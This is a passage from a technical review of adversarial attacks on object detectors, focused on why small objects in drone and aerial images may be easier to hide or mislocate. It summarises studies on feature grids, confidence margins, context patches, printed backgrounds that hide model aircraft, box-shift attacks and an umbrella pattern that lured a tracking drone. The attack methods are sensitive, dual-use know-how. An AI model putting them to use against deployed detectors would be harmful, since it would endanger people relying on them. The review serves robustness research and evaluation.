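Adding a grid with a stride of 4 restores the 16-pixel object's 16 cells and lowers the limit to 16 pixels. On a 640 × 640 image, that grid has 25,600 cells, about three times as many as the other three grids together. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) restores a fine grid of this kind and assigns objects to it by size. At the lower of two size thresholds, 98 per cent of the objects in AI-TOD-v2 and 64 per cent of those in VisDrone go to the fine grid. Detection improved on both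 datasets. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, only the finest grid detected anything, because the objects were too small for the coarser ones. Assigning objects to grids by size can't make them more equal when they all go to the same grid.

Even where the pyramid gives small and large objects the same number of cells, the small object's cells are computed from fewer object pixels. The neck passes information from coarse grids to fine ones, but a coarse cell that contains a 16-pixel object covers mostly background, so the fine grid probably gains mainly information about the object's surroundings.

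### Fewer examples to learn from

A detector learns to give high confidence at the positions that training marks as positive examples of an object. Anchor-based detectors commonly treat an anchor as positive if its IoU with the object's box is at least 0.5.

Suppose that every cell has one anchor of exactly the object's size. If the anchor is off by a fraction a of the object's width and a fraction b of its height, it passes when

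(1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 2/3

The anchor centres that meet this condition occupy an area about a quarter as large as the object, or roughly 64 square pixels for a 16-pixel object. A grid with a stride of 8 has one anchor per 64 square pixels, so the object gets one positive example on average. Objects of 32, 64 and 128 pixels get four each on the grids assigned to them above. An 8-pixel object averages a quarter of an example, so three in four such objects match no anchor. Many detectors then use the anchor that overlaps the object most, however small the overlap.

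Two studies counted matches in real detectors. *S³FD* (2017), which presents a face detector, found that faces matched about three anchors on average, which it considered too few to detect them with high scores, and that tiny faces often matched fewer. It lowered the IoU limit to 0.35, then accepted overlaps as low as 0.1 for faces still short of matches. *RFLA* (2022) placed simulated objects of up to 64 pixels at random and recorded how many positive examples each one received. Tiny objects were at a large disadvantage in Faster R-CNN, which uses anchors, and at a somewhat smaller one in FCOS, which uses points inside the box.

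RFLA's matching rule, which compares the object's box with each cell's receptive field, evens out the number of positive examples across object sizes, but this may not be enough for the very smallest objects. When Cheng and colleagues tested RFLA on driving scenes, its overall AP was 29.7, against 28.9 for Faster R-CNN, but its AP on the smallest class of objects was 0.7 points lower. Three years later, *MAFE R-CNN* (2025) presented another method for balancing positive examples across object sizes. The shortage of examples is well documented, but its effect on the detector's confidence in small objects is mostly inferred.

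### Confidence and margin

The best measurements of confidence by size come from Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*. They ran CenterNet, a one-stage detector, on COCO photographs and divided its detections of people into three equal groups by box size. In the group with the smallest boxes, no detection had a confidence above 0.86. A small person's margin above a threshold of 0.25 was therefore at most 0.61, compared with a theoretical maximum of 0.75.

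This is only weak evidence for a smaller margin, because it concerns one class and one detector, and the groups include false detections as well as real people. Gilg and colleagues also did not report the average confidence for each size. They mainly studied how the same confidence can imply a different chance of being correct for boxes of different sizes. Correcting this bias raised mAP by up to 0.6 points, with larger gains in small models, which an aircraft with little computing power is likely to carry. The correction made almost no difference to two-stage detectors, so how confidence relates to size may depend on the type of detector.

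*Memory Maps for Video Object Detection and Tracking on UAVs* (2023) reports that, on drone footage taken over the sea, most detectors produced boxes around almost every object before the final filtering, with a recall of 1 when confidence was ignored. The detectors missed objects because the boxes had low confidence. Such a detector has little margin between detecting an object and missing it, even without an attacker, although the study didn't separate the results by object size.

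AP by size is much easier to find, but it doesn't separate low confidence from badly placed boxes. On the aerial half of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, a version of Faster R-CNN scored an AP of 11.9 on the smallest of four size classes, 27.3 on the second, 42.2 on the third and 34.4 on the fourth. AP was lowest for the smallest objects, but it did not rise steadily with size. The benchmark leaves out objects of more than 2,000 square pixels, so even the largest class contains nothing much wider than 45 pixels.

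A small margin also doesn't guarantee that an object is easy to attack. If confidence responded linearly to small changes, the L∞ budget needed to hide an object with one candidate box would be

ε = margin ÷ sum of the absolute gradient entries of its confidence

With a threshold of 0.25, the near car's confidence of 0.70 leaves a margin of 0.45, and the other car's confidence of 0.29 leaves a margin of 0.04. If both confidences were equally sensitive to the pixels, the attacker would need 11 times as large an ε to hide the near car. If the near car's confidence were 11 times as sensitive, the same ε would hide both. Gilg and colleagues measured the margins but not the sensitivities. Researchers would have to measure both on the same objects to establish that small objects can be hidden with a smaller ε.

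### How many boxes an attacker has to suppress

An object that covers many cells usually has many candidate boxes, and an attacker has to suppress them all. If each cell produces one candidate, the 16-pixel object has about four at a stride of 8, and the 128-pixel object has about 16 at a stride of 32. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) gives the need to fool many boxes at once as a reason detectors are harder to attack than classifiers.

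How much the extra boxes help depends on whether they fail together. An attack that suppressed each box with 80 per cent probability, independently of the others, would remove all four boxes 41 per cent of the time and all 16 only 3 per cent of the time. But neighbouring cells have overlapping receptive fields and use the same filters, so one perturbation can lower many of their confidences together. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can aim for this. The large object's advantage may be greater in a transfer attack, where the perturbation fits the real detector less well and some boxes may survive by chance. DETR may offer less of this protection because it has only one box per object.

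*Category-wise Attack* (2020) reports that small objects were more vulnerable than large ones, which fits this account. The attack tries to suppress all the key points that CenterNet uses to mark likely object centres on a map of the image. The paper suggests that large objects may be less vulnerable because they have more key points to suppress, but it does not test this explanation. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, AP fell by roughly the same percentage in every class, even though classes such as bottles and buses usually differ greatly in size. One version of the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, so any difference between sizes would be hard to detect.

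### Most of the receptive field is background

A cell's receptive field can be far larger than a small object. For example, a simple backbone might have two ordinary layers after each layer that halves the resolution, all with 3 × 3 filters. After three halvings, the stride is 8 and the receptive field is 71 pixels wide, or 5,041 pixels in total. An object of 16 × 16 pixels fills 5 per cent of that. The remaining 4,785 pixels are not far from the 4,000 surrounding pixels assumed in the toy model.

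After five halvings, the stride is 32 and the receptive field is 311 pixels wide. A 128-pixel object fills 17 per cent of that field, so even for a large object, most of the field is background. If the neck passes information from this coarse grid to the fine one, the fine cell's receptive field becomes at least as wide, and the 16-pixel object's share of it drops to about 0.3 per cent.

These shares understate the object's influence, because more paths through the network lead to a cell from the centre of its receptive field than from the edge, and training can give the background little weight. The arithmetic shows that an attacker could affect the detection of a small object mainly by changing its surroundings, but experiments are needed to test whether this works on real detectors.

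### A patch in the corner of the image

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a patch that did not overlap the target objects. They resized PASCAL VOC photographs to 416 × 416 pixels and pasted a 100 × 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner, covering less than 6 per cent of the image. For each class, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, then optimized the patch to lower the probability of that class wherever those objects appeared.

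With a separate patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. A white patch and a patch of random noise left it at about 76, so covering the corner did not cause the fall. The score also excluded false detections at the patch, so the fall reflects objects the detector no longer recognized. A single patch per class, computed on some images and tested on others, was about as effective. Similar patches on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, reduced AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

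To test whether the influence travelled through the receptive field, Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot mix information from neighbouring positions. The universal patch then had no effect, with mAP at 59.6 both with and without it. But that score was 17 points below the ordinary detector's on clean images, partly because the change also reduces the network's capacity. They also trained a version with the original architecture, penalizing sensitivity to regions outside each object's box. It scored 76.1 on clean images and 64.8 under attack, so training can reduce YOLOv2's dependence on context with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

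The study doesn't compare objects by size, and its results by class show no obvious pattern. Under the attack on individual images, AP fell by 42 per cent for trains, which tend to fill much of a photograph, by 21 per cent for bottles and by 7 per cent for dining tables. Large objects may lie closer to the patch, though, so this comparison isn't strong evidence against a size effect.

### Aircraft on a printed background

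Two papers from 2023 describe attacks on aerial detectors that alter the ground around the target. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, the researchers placed model aircraft on printed patterned backgrounds, leaving the aircraft uncovered. They had trained the detectors on DOTA and the patterns on RSOD, another public collection of aerial images. The table gives the average confidence over 18 model aircraft.

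| Detector | Without a pattern | Pattern computed on the same detector | Pattern computed on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.000 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

Oddly, the pattern from YOLOv5 worked better on Faster R-CNN than the one computed for Faster R-CNN itself.

In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment to 20 detectors, using 1:400 scale models of aircraft. Their method cuts the aircraft's outline out of the pattern and optimizes only the pixels around it. During training, the pattern is placed next to real aircraft in the images, and the optimization lowers the detector's confidence in everything it finds. Ten detectors missed all 18 aircraft when tested against a pattern computed for them, and the highest average confidence was 0.438. A pattern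 computed on the smallest version of YOLOv5 kept every detector's average at or below 0.208. The researchers counted every confidence below 0.2 as zero, so an average of zero means that no confidence reached 0.2.

They also tried an earlier type of patch, placed beside the aircraft, which left average confidences between 0.60 and 0.99. Patches of this type also had little effect when they had the same size and location as their own, which suggests that the pattern itself matters, not just the presence of something unusual around the aircraft.

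The second paper extends the first, and several rows of results are identical in both, so they are not independent confirmations. Neither paper measures how much of a detector's confidence on unaltered images comes from the surroundings. The researchers inferred the importance of context from heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a model's output. Saha and colleagues had found standard Grad-CAM unsuitable for detectors because it averages over positions. When they applied it to the detection of one boat, it highlighted all three boats in the image. The fall in confidence is much stronger evidence than the heat maps. But because neither paper compares targets by their size in pixels, the results only establish that aerial detectors can be very sensitive to the background right next to an aircraft.

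### Do small objects depend more on context?

Detectors in general use context. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, blacked out either the background or the object in COCO photographs. YOLOv3 scored 4.7 per cent higher with the object blacked out than with the background blacked out, though the black rectangle over the object still revealed its position and size.

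They did not analyse the effect of object size, but their results by class suggest there may be one. When the background was removed, YOLOv3 lost more than 65 per cent on baseball gloves, handbags and books, which are usually small in photographs, and did better than usual on cats, beds and giraffes, which are usually large. But the two groups also differ in how distinctive they look, and a book on a black background may be hard to recognize at any size.

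Context helps both people and neural networks recognize small objects more than large ones. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) tested people and a neural network on objects of four sizes, either cropped to the bounding box or shown in the full scene. For the smallest objects, people were 4.7 times as accurate with the full scene as with the crop, and the network was 2.5 times as accurate. For the largest objects, people were 1.1 times as accurate and the network 1.05 times.

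Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, made a similar comparison for image retrieval, in which a model finds other objects of the same class in a large database. They took COCO objects, replaced everything outside each object's outline with grey, and computed a description from the cells inside the outline. Averaged over ten networks, the largest third of objects kept 80 per cent of their full-image accuracy, the middle third 42 per cent and the smallest third 20 per cent, and the order was the same in every network.

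Part of this loss comes from missing clues such as a road or a table, and part from the grey itself. When retrieval failed, the object's description had become slightly more similar to objects on plain backgrounds than to objects of its own class. The grey had affected cells inside the object. This matters for attacks because the toy model implies that surroundings make an object more vulnerable only when they can change its score without contributing much evidence. However, replacing the whole background with grey is a far larger change than 8 levels per pixel, and Meivar and Avidan did not optimize the fill to cause errors.

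There is less evidence from detectors. *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection* (2015) added context to a detector and found that the objects it recovered tended to be small or heavily hidden, but this finding was judged from example images. The closest to a direct test under attack is still Li and colleagues' finding that background perturbations reduce AP by a larger proportion for small objects. Detecting small objects probably does depend more on their surroundings, since people, recognition networks and retrieval networks all rely more on context when objects are smaller. To test this in drone detectors, someone would need to repeat the corner-patch or printed-background attack on scenes with both near and distant cars, keep the patch's size and distance in proportion to each car, and report recall by size.

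## Why small boxes tolerate less position error

An attack can spoil a detection without lowering its confidence. If the detector still detects a car but draws the box a few pixels to one side, the IoU with the annotator's box may be too low for the detection to count. Such an error lowers both precision and recall, as a wrong class does.

### The arithmetic of a shifted box

Take a square box w pixels wide and a prediction of the same size that sits d pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share a strip that is w − d wide and w high. Together they cover two full boxes minus that strip, so

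IoU = w(w − d) ÷ (2w² − w(w − d)) = (w − d) ÷ (w + d)

If the prediction is d pixels too far to the right and also d pixels too low, the shared area is a square with sides of w − d:

IoU = (w − d)² ÷ (2w² − (w − d)²)

With d = 1, the IoU of a 10-pixel box falls to 0.82 after the sideways shift and 0.68 after the diagonal one. For a 100-pixel box, it falls to 0.98 and 0.96. All four values pass a limit of 0.5, but the small box fails a limit of 0.75 after the diagonal shift. COCO uses ten limits, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The large box passes all ten after either shift, while the small box passes seven after the sideways shift and four after the diagonal one.

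The table gives the largest shift, in pixels along each axis, that a detection can have and still count.

| Box width | Sideways, IoU 0.5 | Diagonal, IoU 0.5 | Sideways, IoU 0.75 | Diagonal, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 7.4 |

Long, thin boxes tolerate even less error across their short side. The car seen from 200 m measures 10 × 4 pixels after shrinking. If its box is one pixel off across the car's width, the IoU drops to 0.6, and if it is two pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.33.

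### Whether the error shrinks with the object

IoU depends only on the ratio of the shift d to the box width w, so moving a 100-pixel box by 10 pixels lowers IoU by as much as moving a 10-pixel box by one. Small boxes are therefore at a disadvantage only if the error in pixels does not shrink in proportion to the object.

Even without an attack, a detector's box error does not seem to shrink in proportion to object size. Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023), in *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, trained a detector on DOTA and divided each test object's box error, which included errors in width and height, by the object's size. The ratio rose as objects got smaller. Small boxes therefore tend to start with a lower IoU, so an attacker needs to move them less to make them fail.

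How far an attack moves a box depends partly on how the detector expresses position. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows*, give the usual form for detectors with anchors, in which the output for horizontal position is

(x − xₐ) ÷ wₐ

Here x is the centre of the box, and xₐ and wₐ are the centre and width of the anchor. If an attack changes this output by 0.1, the box moves by a tenth of the anchor's width. When every anchor fits its object, this shift lowers the IoU to 0.82 for small and large objects alike.

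This does not hold for objects smaller than the smallest anchor. If that anchor is 32 pixels wide, the same change in output moves a 10-pixel object's box by 3.2 pixels, and its IoU falls to 0.52. The disadvantage should therefore be greatest for the smallest objects, though it also depends on whether an attack changes the outputs equally for objects of all sizes.

### A one-pixel shift on COCO

*Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) measured how strongly AP reacts to changes in box position alone, without attacking any images. Borji took the boxes that Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, had predicted on COCO's validation photographs and moved each one by a fixed number of pixels in one of eight directions chosen at random, keeping its confidence unchanged. Borji then did the same with the annotators' own boxes, which were entered as predictions with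 a confidence of 1 and were therefore perfect by definition before the shift.

| Fall in AP | Mask R-CNN's boxes | Annotators' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All objects, 1 pixel | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| All objects, 2 pixels | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Small objects, 1 pixel | 23.1% | 41.7% |
| Medium objects, 1 pixel | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| Large objects, 1 pixel | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| All objects, 1 pixel, IoU limit of 0.5 only | 1.5% | 3.8% |
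| All objects, 1 pixel, IoU limit of 0.75 only | 9.6% | 18.7% |

With Mask R-CNN's boxes, small objects lost about 17 times as much as large ones. The annotators' boxes lost more overall, presumably because they passed all ten IoU thresholds before they were shifted. Many of the detector's boxes already failed the strict thresholds, and some of the random shifts must have moved a box closer to the ground truth.

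Borji moved every box by the same number of pixels, so the arithmetic above already predicts that small boxes are affected more. The experiment shows how large the effect is and how much it depends on the IoU limit. At a limit of 0.5, a one-pixel shift hardly matters on COCO. It would matter more on VisDrone, which uses COCO's ten limits and has smaller objects.

Detectors make position errors like these on tiny objects even without an attack. *The 1st Tiny Object Detection Challenge*, a 2020 competition, used TinyPerson, a dataset of very distant people, and its organizers scored entries at an IoU limit of 0.25 as well as 0.5. On this dataset, Faster R-CNN often finds a tiny person but rarely places the box accurately. For people of 2 to 20 pixels, Sun, Yang and colleagues list its AP as 64.1 at a limit of 0.25, 43.6 at 0.5 and 5.4 at 0.75.

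### Attacks on box position

A detector's training loss has separate terms for class and position, so an attacker can increase either one. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) defines a separate attack on each term under the same L∞ budget. In remote sensing, researchers have added a position term to attacks on class and confidence.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, changed pixel values by up to 10 levels in selected areas inside the objects' boxes. These areas covered about 6 per cent of the image. The attack's position term is the IoU between an object's original box and the box that overlaps it most after the attack. The attack lowers this IoU until the two boxes no longer overlap. The table gives mAP on 2,000 images from DIOR, a remote-sensing dataset with 20 classes.

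| Detector | No attack | Attack on class scores | Attack on class scores and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| FCOS | 87.3 | 55.8 | 47.0 |
| RetinaNet | 87.3 | 42.9 | 39.6 |

The position term lowered the detectors' scores by a further 3 to 9 points. This is weak evidence that boxes drifted off their objects, because the term also falls to zero when a box disappears, and most objects in the example images went undetected. The results are not broken down by object size.

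Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, distort the box's shape instead. Their extra loss term pushes the detector to lengthen the long side of each box and shorten the short side. If the long side grows by a factor s, the short side shrinks by the same factor and the centre stays put, then

IoU = 1 ÷ (2s − 1)

At s = 1.5, the IoU is 0.5 for objects of any size, so a distortion proportional to the box does not put small objects at a disadvantage.

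Dai et al. tested this on YOLOv4 with NWPU VHR-10, a remote-sensing dataset with ten classes, and let the attack change pixel values by up to 6 levels. An iterative gradient-sign attack cut mAP from 89.5 to 3.1 per cent without the new term and to 0.8 per cent with it. They tried 100 weights for the term and chose the one that worked best on the test images, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

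The effect of the new term varied by class. It lowered AP from 9.1 to 0.1 per cent for tennis courts and from 6.6 to 1.6 for aircraft, but AP rose from 0.3 to 1.6 for storage tanks and from 0.3 to 2.2 for vehicles. When Dai et al. used PGD, AP for vehicles rose from 0.3 to 8.8.

They attribute this to vehicles and tanks often standing close together, so a distorted box can overlap a neighbour of the same class and count as a correct detection of that neighbour. The original attack had also already removed nearly all the vehicles, so the new term could add little. Still, the result suggests that position attacks may not always hurt small objects most, since cars in a full car park are both small and tightly packed.

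### How much of this is about the metric

A detector that places a car's box one pixel off has still found the car. If AP falls because boxes moved slightly, one can fairly object that the score has fallen more than the detector's usefulness has.

There is good evidence for this objection. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared drone images in which the median person measures 12 × 19 pixels. A shift of two pixels sideways and one pixel down lowers the IoU of such a box to 0.65, and that of a 4 × 12 box to 0.30. They rescored the detections that had failed an IoU limit of 0.5 and had no other person nearby to match. For this they used the measure that *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* had proposed. For two boxes of equal size, it is

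exp(−δ ÷ C)

where δ is the distance between their centres and C is set to the average object size, here 15.6 pixels. With a limit of 0.5 on this measure, 83.8 per cent of the failed detections counted as correct.

That share is too high because the limit accepts a box of the right size up to 10.8 pixels from the true centre. A box that far off could lie almost entirely to one side of a person 12 pixels wide. But the median distance between centres was only 4.5 pixels, which suggests that many of the failed boxes at least partly covered the person.

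People are also more forgiving of errors on small objects. Le Jeune and Mokraoui collected more than 3,000 ratings from 75 participants, who scored from 1 to 5 how well boxes located objects. When a small and a large box had the same IoU, people rated the small one higher. IoU still agreed fairly well with the ratings (rank correlation 0.67), and better than the distance-based measure did (0.55). So IoU is too strict on small objects, but replacing it with a distance may reduce agreement with people.

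The annotators' boxes are also uncertain. Sun, Yang and colleagues inspected 532 boxes in ten AI-TOD images and judged 34.2 per cent of them faulty because they were loose or inaccurate, or contained only background. *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection* (2024) scored one person's annotations against COCO's as if he were a detector, and he did very badly on small objects.

The organizers of the ImageNet challenge allowed for this long ago. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) puts the average human error at about 5 pixels on each dimension and lowers the IoU limit for a w × h object to

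min(0.5, wh ÷ ((w + 10)(h + 10)))

For a 10 × 10 object the limit is 0.25. The rule affects only objects smaller than about 25 × 25 pixels.

The problem also affects training, because detectors learn from these boxes. When Sun, Yang and colleagues moved the centres of the training boxes at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, AP on unaltered test boxes fell by 40 per cent overall and by 66.7 per cent for the tiniest objects. Zhang and Su found that a training loss meant to make confidence match correctness instead lowered the confidence of well-placed boxes on small people when an IoU of 0.5 defined "correct". Strictness about position can therefore reduce the margin an attacker has to overcome.

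### When position matters in use

For counting, exact position hardly matters. *POLO* (2024) counts animals in drone images with a detector that returns only a point for each animal.

For locating an object on the ground, the relevant error is in metres. In the example of a drone at 100 m, each pixel of the shrunken image covers about 23 cm, so a two-pixel error puts a car about 46 cm from its true position. The error would be the same for a bus, even though the car's IoU falls further. A second camera aimed at that position would still have the car in view unless it was zoomed in very closely. In a satellite image with 0.81 m pixels, a two-pixel error is about 1.6 m, which could matter for telling apart cars in neighbouring parking spaces.

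Proportional error matters when the box is used to measure distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that follow a person by keeping the box centred and its size constant. Estimated distance is inversely proportional to the height of the box, so an error of two pixels changes the estimate by about 10 per cent for a person 20 pixels tall and 1 per cent for one 200 pixels tall. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker draw too small a box, so the drone flew closer to compensate. When they knew the tracking model, every attack brought the drone close enough to be captured, disrupted or crashed. They mainly considered drones within 20 m of the person, so their results confirm that a wrong box is dangerous, but not that the danger is greater for small objects.

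Position errors can also build up over time. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) found that in driving scenes, displacing a box in as little as one frame can give a tracker a false velocity that persists after the detector has recovered. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) describes an attack on drone trackers in which boxes in VisDrone video drifted into the background and did not return. Many trackers link boxes between frames by their overlap, and a small object loses that overlap after moving only a few pixels.

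Position errors can affect even object counts, because non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove duplicate boxes. Suppose it deletes boxes with an IoU above 0.5, and an attack moves two candidate boxes for the same car 4 pixels apart. If the boxes are 100 pixels wide, their IoU is 0.92 and the filter deletes one. If they are 10 pixels wide, their IoU is 0.43, so the filter keeps both and the detector counts the car twice.

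## How vulnerability is measured by object size

A detector under attack may score lower on small objects than on large ones for several reasons. Small objects may be hard to detect even in clean images. The detector may miss them after any slight disturbance, including random noise. Or they may be adversarially vulnerable, meaning that they are especially easy to hide or mislabel with a perturbation chosen for that purpose. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to score the detector at each object size on clean images, under random noise and under attack.

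Suppose a detector has an AP of 20 on small objects and 50 on large ones. Random noise lowers these scores to 17 and 49, and an attack with the same budget lowers them to 15 and 42. Under attack, small objects lose a larger share of their clean AP (25 per cent, against 16 per cent for large ones), but noise alone accounts for 3 of the 5 points they lose. Measured from the scores under noise, the attack lowers AP by 12 per cent on small objects and 14 per cent on large ones. In this invented example, small objects are harder to detect and more sensitive to noise, but replacing random noise with a chosen perturbation has a slightly larger effect on large objects.

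### A transfer attack on COCO photographs

The most direct comparison by size comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who used COCO photographs, most of them taken from the ground. They attacked all 5,000 validation images with EBAD, a method that computes one perturbation using several detectors at once and adjusts each detector's weight according to how well the perturbation works on another detector. No pixel value could change by more than 10 levels.

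The first version of the attack used Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer backbone and YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone to compute the perturbations, and RetinaNet for feedback. The attacked images were then run through 23 detectors, 20 of which the attack had not used. The table gives the relative drop in AP for five of the 23. RTMDet-X is a more recent one-stage detector, and Grounding DINO finds objects from text descriptions.

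| Detector (backbone) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 27.23% | 16.93% | 13.50% |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 27.98% | 17.61% | 17.52% |
| RTMDet-X | 18.89% | 8.54% | 5.64% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 11.89% | 5.49% | 1.46% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 20.83% | 17.66% | 22.37% |

Small objects lost a larger share of their AP than large objects did on every detector except YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, one of the two detectors used to compute the attack.

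EBAD mainly aims to change an object's class, so these figures don't show that small objects went undetected. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tested EBAD on YOLOv3 with a larger budget. The share of objects that the detector found and labelled correctly fell by 51.0 per cent. When they treated all classes as one, so that only position counted, AP fell by 19.5 per cent. Many of the small objects in Nguyen and colleagues' test may therefore have kept their boxes but received the wrong label. Some may also have failed because their boxes moved by a pixel or two, since the results by size are averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds.

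### Percentages and points

The same fall in AP is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one. Small objects start with lower scores, so their larger relative drops might partly reflect how hard they are to detect.

Nguyen and colleagues give only the percentage drop in AP for each object size, but the clean scores can be worked out from these drops. They calculated each drop from two AP values with one decimal place, and their three versions of the attack give three drops per size. On small objects, Faster R-CNN with the 101-layer backbone lost 27.23 per cent of its AP in two versions and 33.04 per cent in the other. The only clean AP between 15 and 28 that fits both figures is 22.4, which fell to 16.3 or 15.0. The same calculation gives the other scores in this table to within about 0.1.

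| Detector | Clean AP, small | Clean AP, large | Points lost, small | Points lost, medium | Points lost, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 22.4 | 51.1 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| DETR | 26.8 | 58.8 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| RTMDet-X | 36.0 | 69.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 43.7 | 75.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

On Faster R-CNN and DETR, small objects lost the fewest AP points but the largest share of their AP. On RTMDet-X and Grounding DINO, they lost the most by both measures, so a low starting AP can't fully explain their vulnerability on those two models.

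Whether to measure the drop in AP as a percentage or in points depends on the question. Suppose an attack removes one in five of a detector's correct detections, whatever the object's size. If AP is roughly the share of objects found, it falls from 22 to about 18 for small objects and from 51 to about 41 for large ones. Large objects lose more than twice as many points, even though every detected object faced the same risk. The percentage drop is the better guide to whether a detected car is likely to stay detected, but an operator who wants to know how many of 100 distant cars an attack will hide needs the drop in points.

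Relative drops become unreliable when the clean score is very low. If a detector has an AP of 2 on the tiniest objects, losing one point is a 50 per cent drop. Ideally, a study reports the clean score for each size next to the score under attack, so that readers can calculate both the absolute and relative drops.

### How much of the loss is noise

For random noise of up to 10 levels, Nguyen and colleagues didn't split their results by object size. The relative drops for all objects together, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, were as follows.

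| Detector | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.32% | 15.14% |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 5.54% | 16.61% |
| RTMDet-X | 3.83% | 7.53% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.45% | 4.12% |

Noise alone reduced Faster R-CNN's performance about a third as much as the attack did, and Grounding DINO's about three fifths as much. The comparison is rough because EBAD changed pixels by only about 5 levels on average after several steps, half the limit.

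This is a serious gap in the evidence. The results on RTMDet-X and Grounding DINO are the strongest evidence that small objects lose more by both measures, but noise might also account for the largest part of the loss on these two detectors. In the toy model, random noise shifts a small object's score by a much larger fraction than a large object's. If real detectors behave similarly, much of the 11.89 per cent drop on Grounding DINO could come from sensitivity to noise. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that small objects are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks is plausible, but this experiment can't rule out that they are more vulnerable to any disturbance.

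Running each detector once more over the same 5,000 images, with random noise added and AP recorded by object size, would fill the gap. This would take little extra compute because random noise needs no gradients or substitute models.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Each of the three versions of the attack computed the perturbation on a different set of detectors. The second added FCOS and SSD to the original pair, and the third combined YOLOv3 with GLIP, another text-prompted detector. Three detectors were therefore tested against both an attack computed partly on them and one computed only on other detectors. The table gives their relative drops for small and large objects.

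| Detector (backbone) | Computed on others: small, large | Computed partly on this detector: small, large |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 24.53%, 11.23% | 37.26%, 27.65% |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 20.81%, 11.11% | 30.61%, 30.11% |
| GLIP (Swin-T) | 14.10%, 6.29% | 22.03%, 13.73% |

When the perturbation came from other detectors, small objects lost about twice the share that large ones did. When it came partly from the detector being tested, the ratio fell to 1.3 for Faster R-CNN, 1.0 for FCOS and 1.6 for GLIP. This fits the idea that a large object has more candidate boxes, some of which survive by chance when the perturbation isn't fully matched to the detector.

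The attack's strength could also explain part of the change. The attack never used DETR to compute the perturbation, yet DETR's ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.2 when the attack used four detectors instead of two. As losses grow, the ratio has to approach 1, because the loss cannot exceed 100 per cent for any object size.

White-box attacks can reduce an ordinary detector's AP to almost zero for objects of every size. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked Faster R-CNN on COCO with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels. AP fell from 24.3 to 0.0 for small objects, from 44.1 to 0.0 for medium ones and from 52.6 to 0.1 for large ones. These results can't show which size is more vulnerable, because the relative drop is about 100 per cent for every size and the absolute drop is almost equal to the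 clean score.

A fairer test needs a detector that keeps some of its accuracy under attack. Li, Chen and Hu also trained detectors on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The detectors' backbones had already been adversarially trained to classify images. The next table shows how much accuracy these detectors lost under the same attack, which raises only the classification part of the loss. AP points are in brackets. DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster.

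| Adversarially trained detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 63% (9.4) | 54% (17.5) | 45% (18.5) |
| FCOS | 61% (10.0) | 52% (17.2) | 45% (18.4) |
| DN-DETR | 58% (7.2) | 48% (16.4) | 46% (22.9) |

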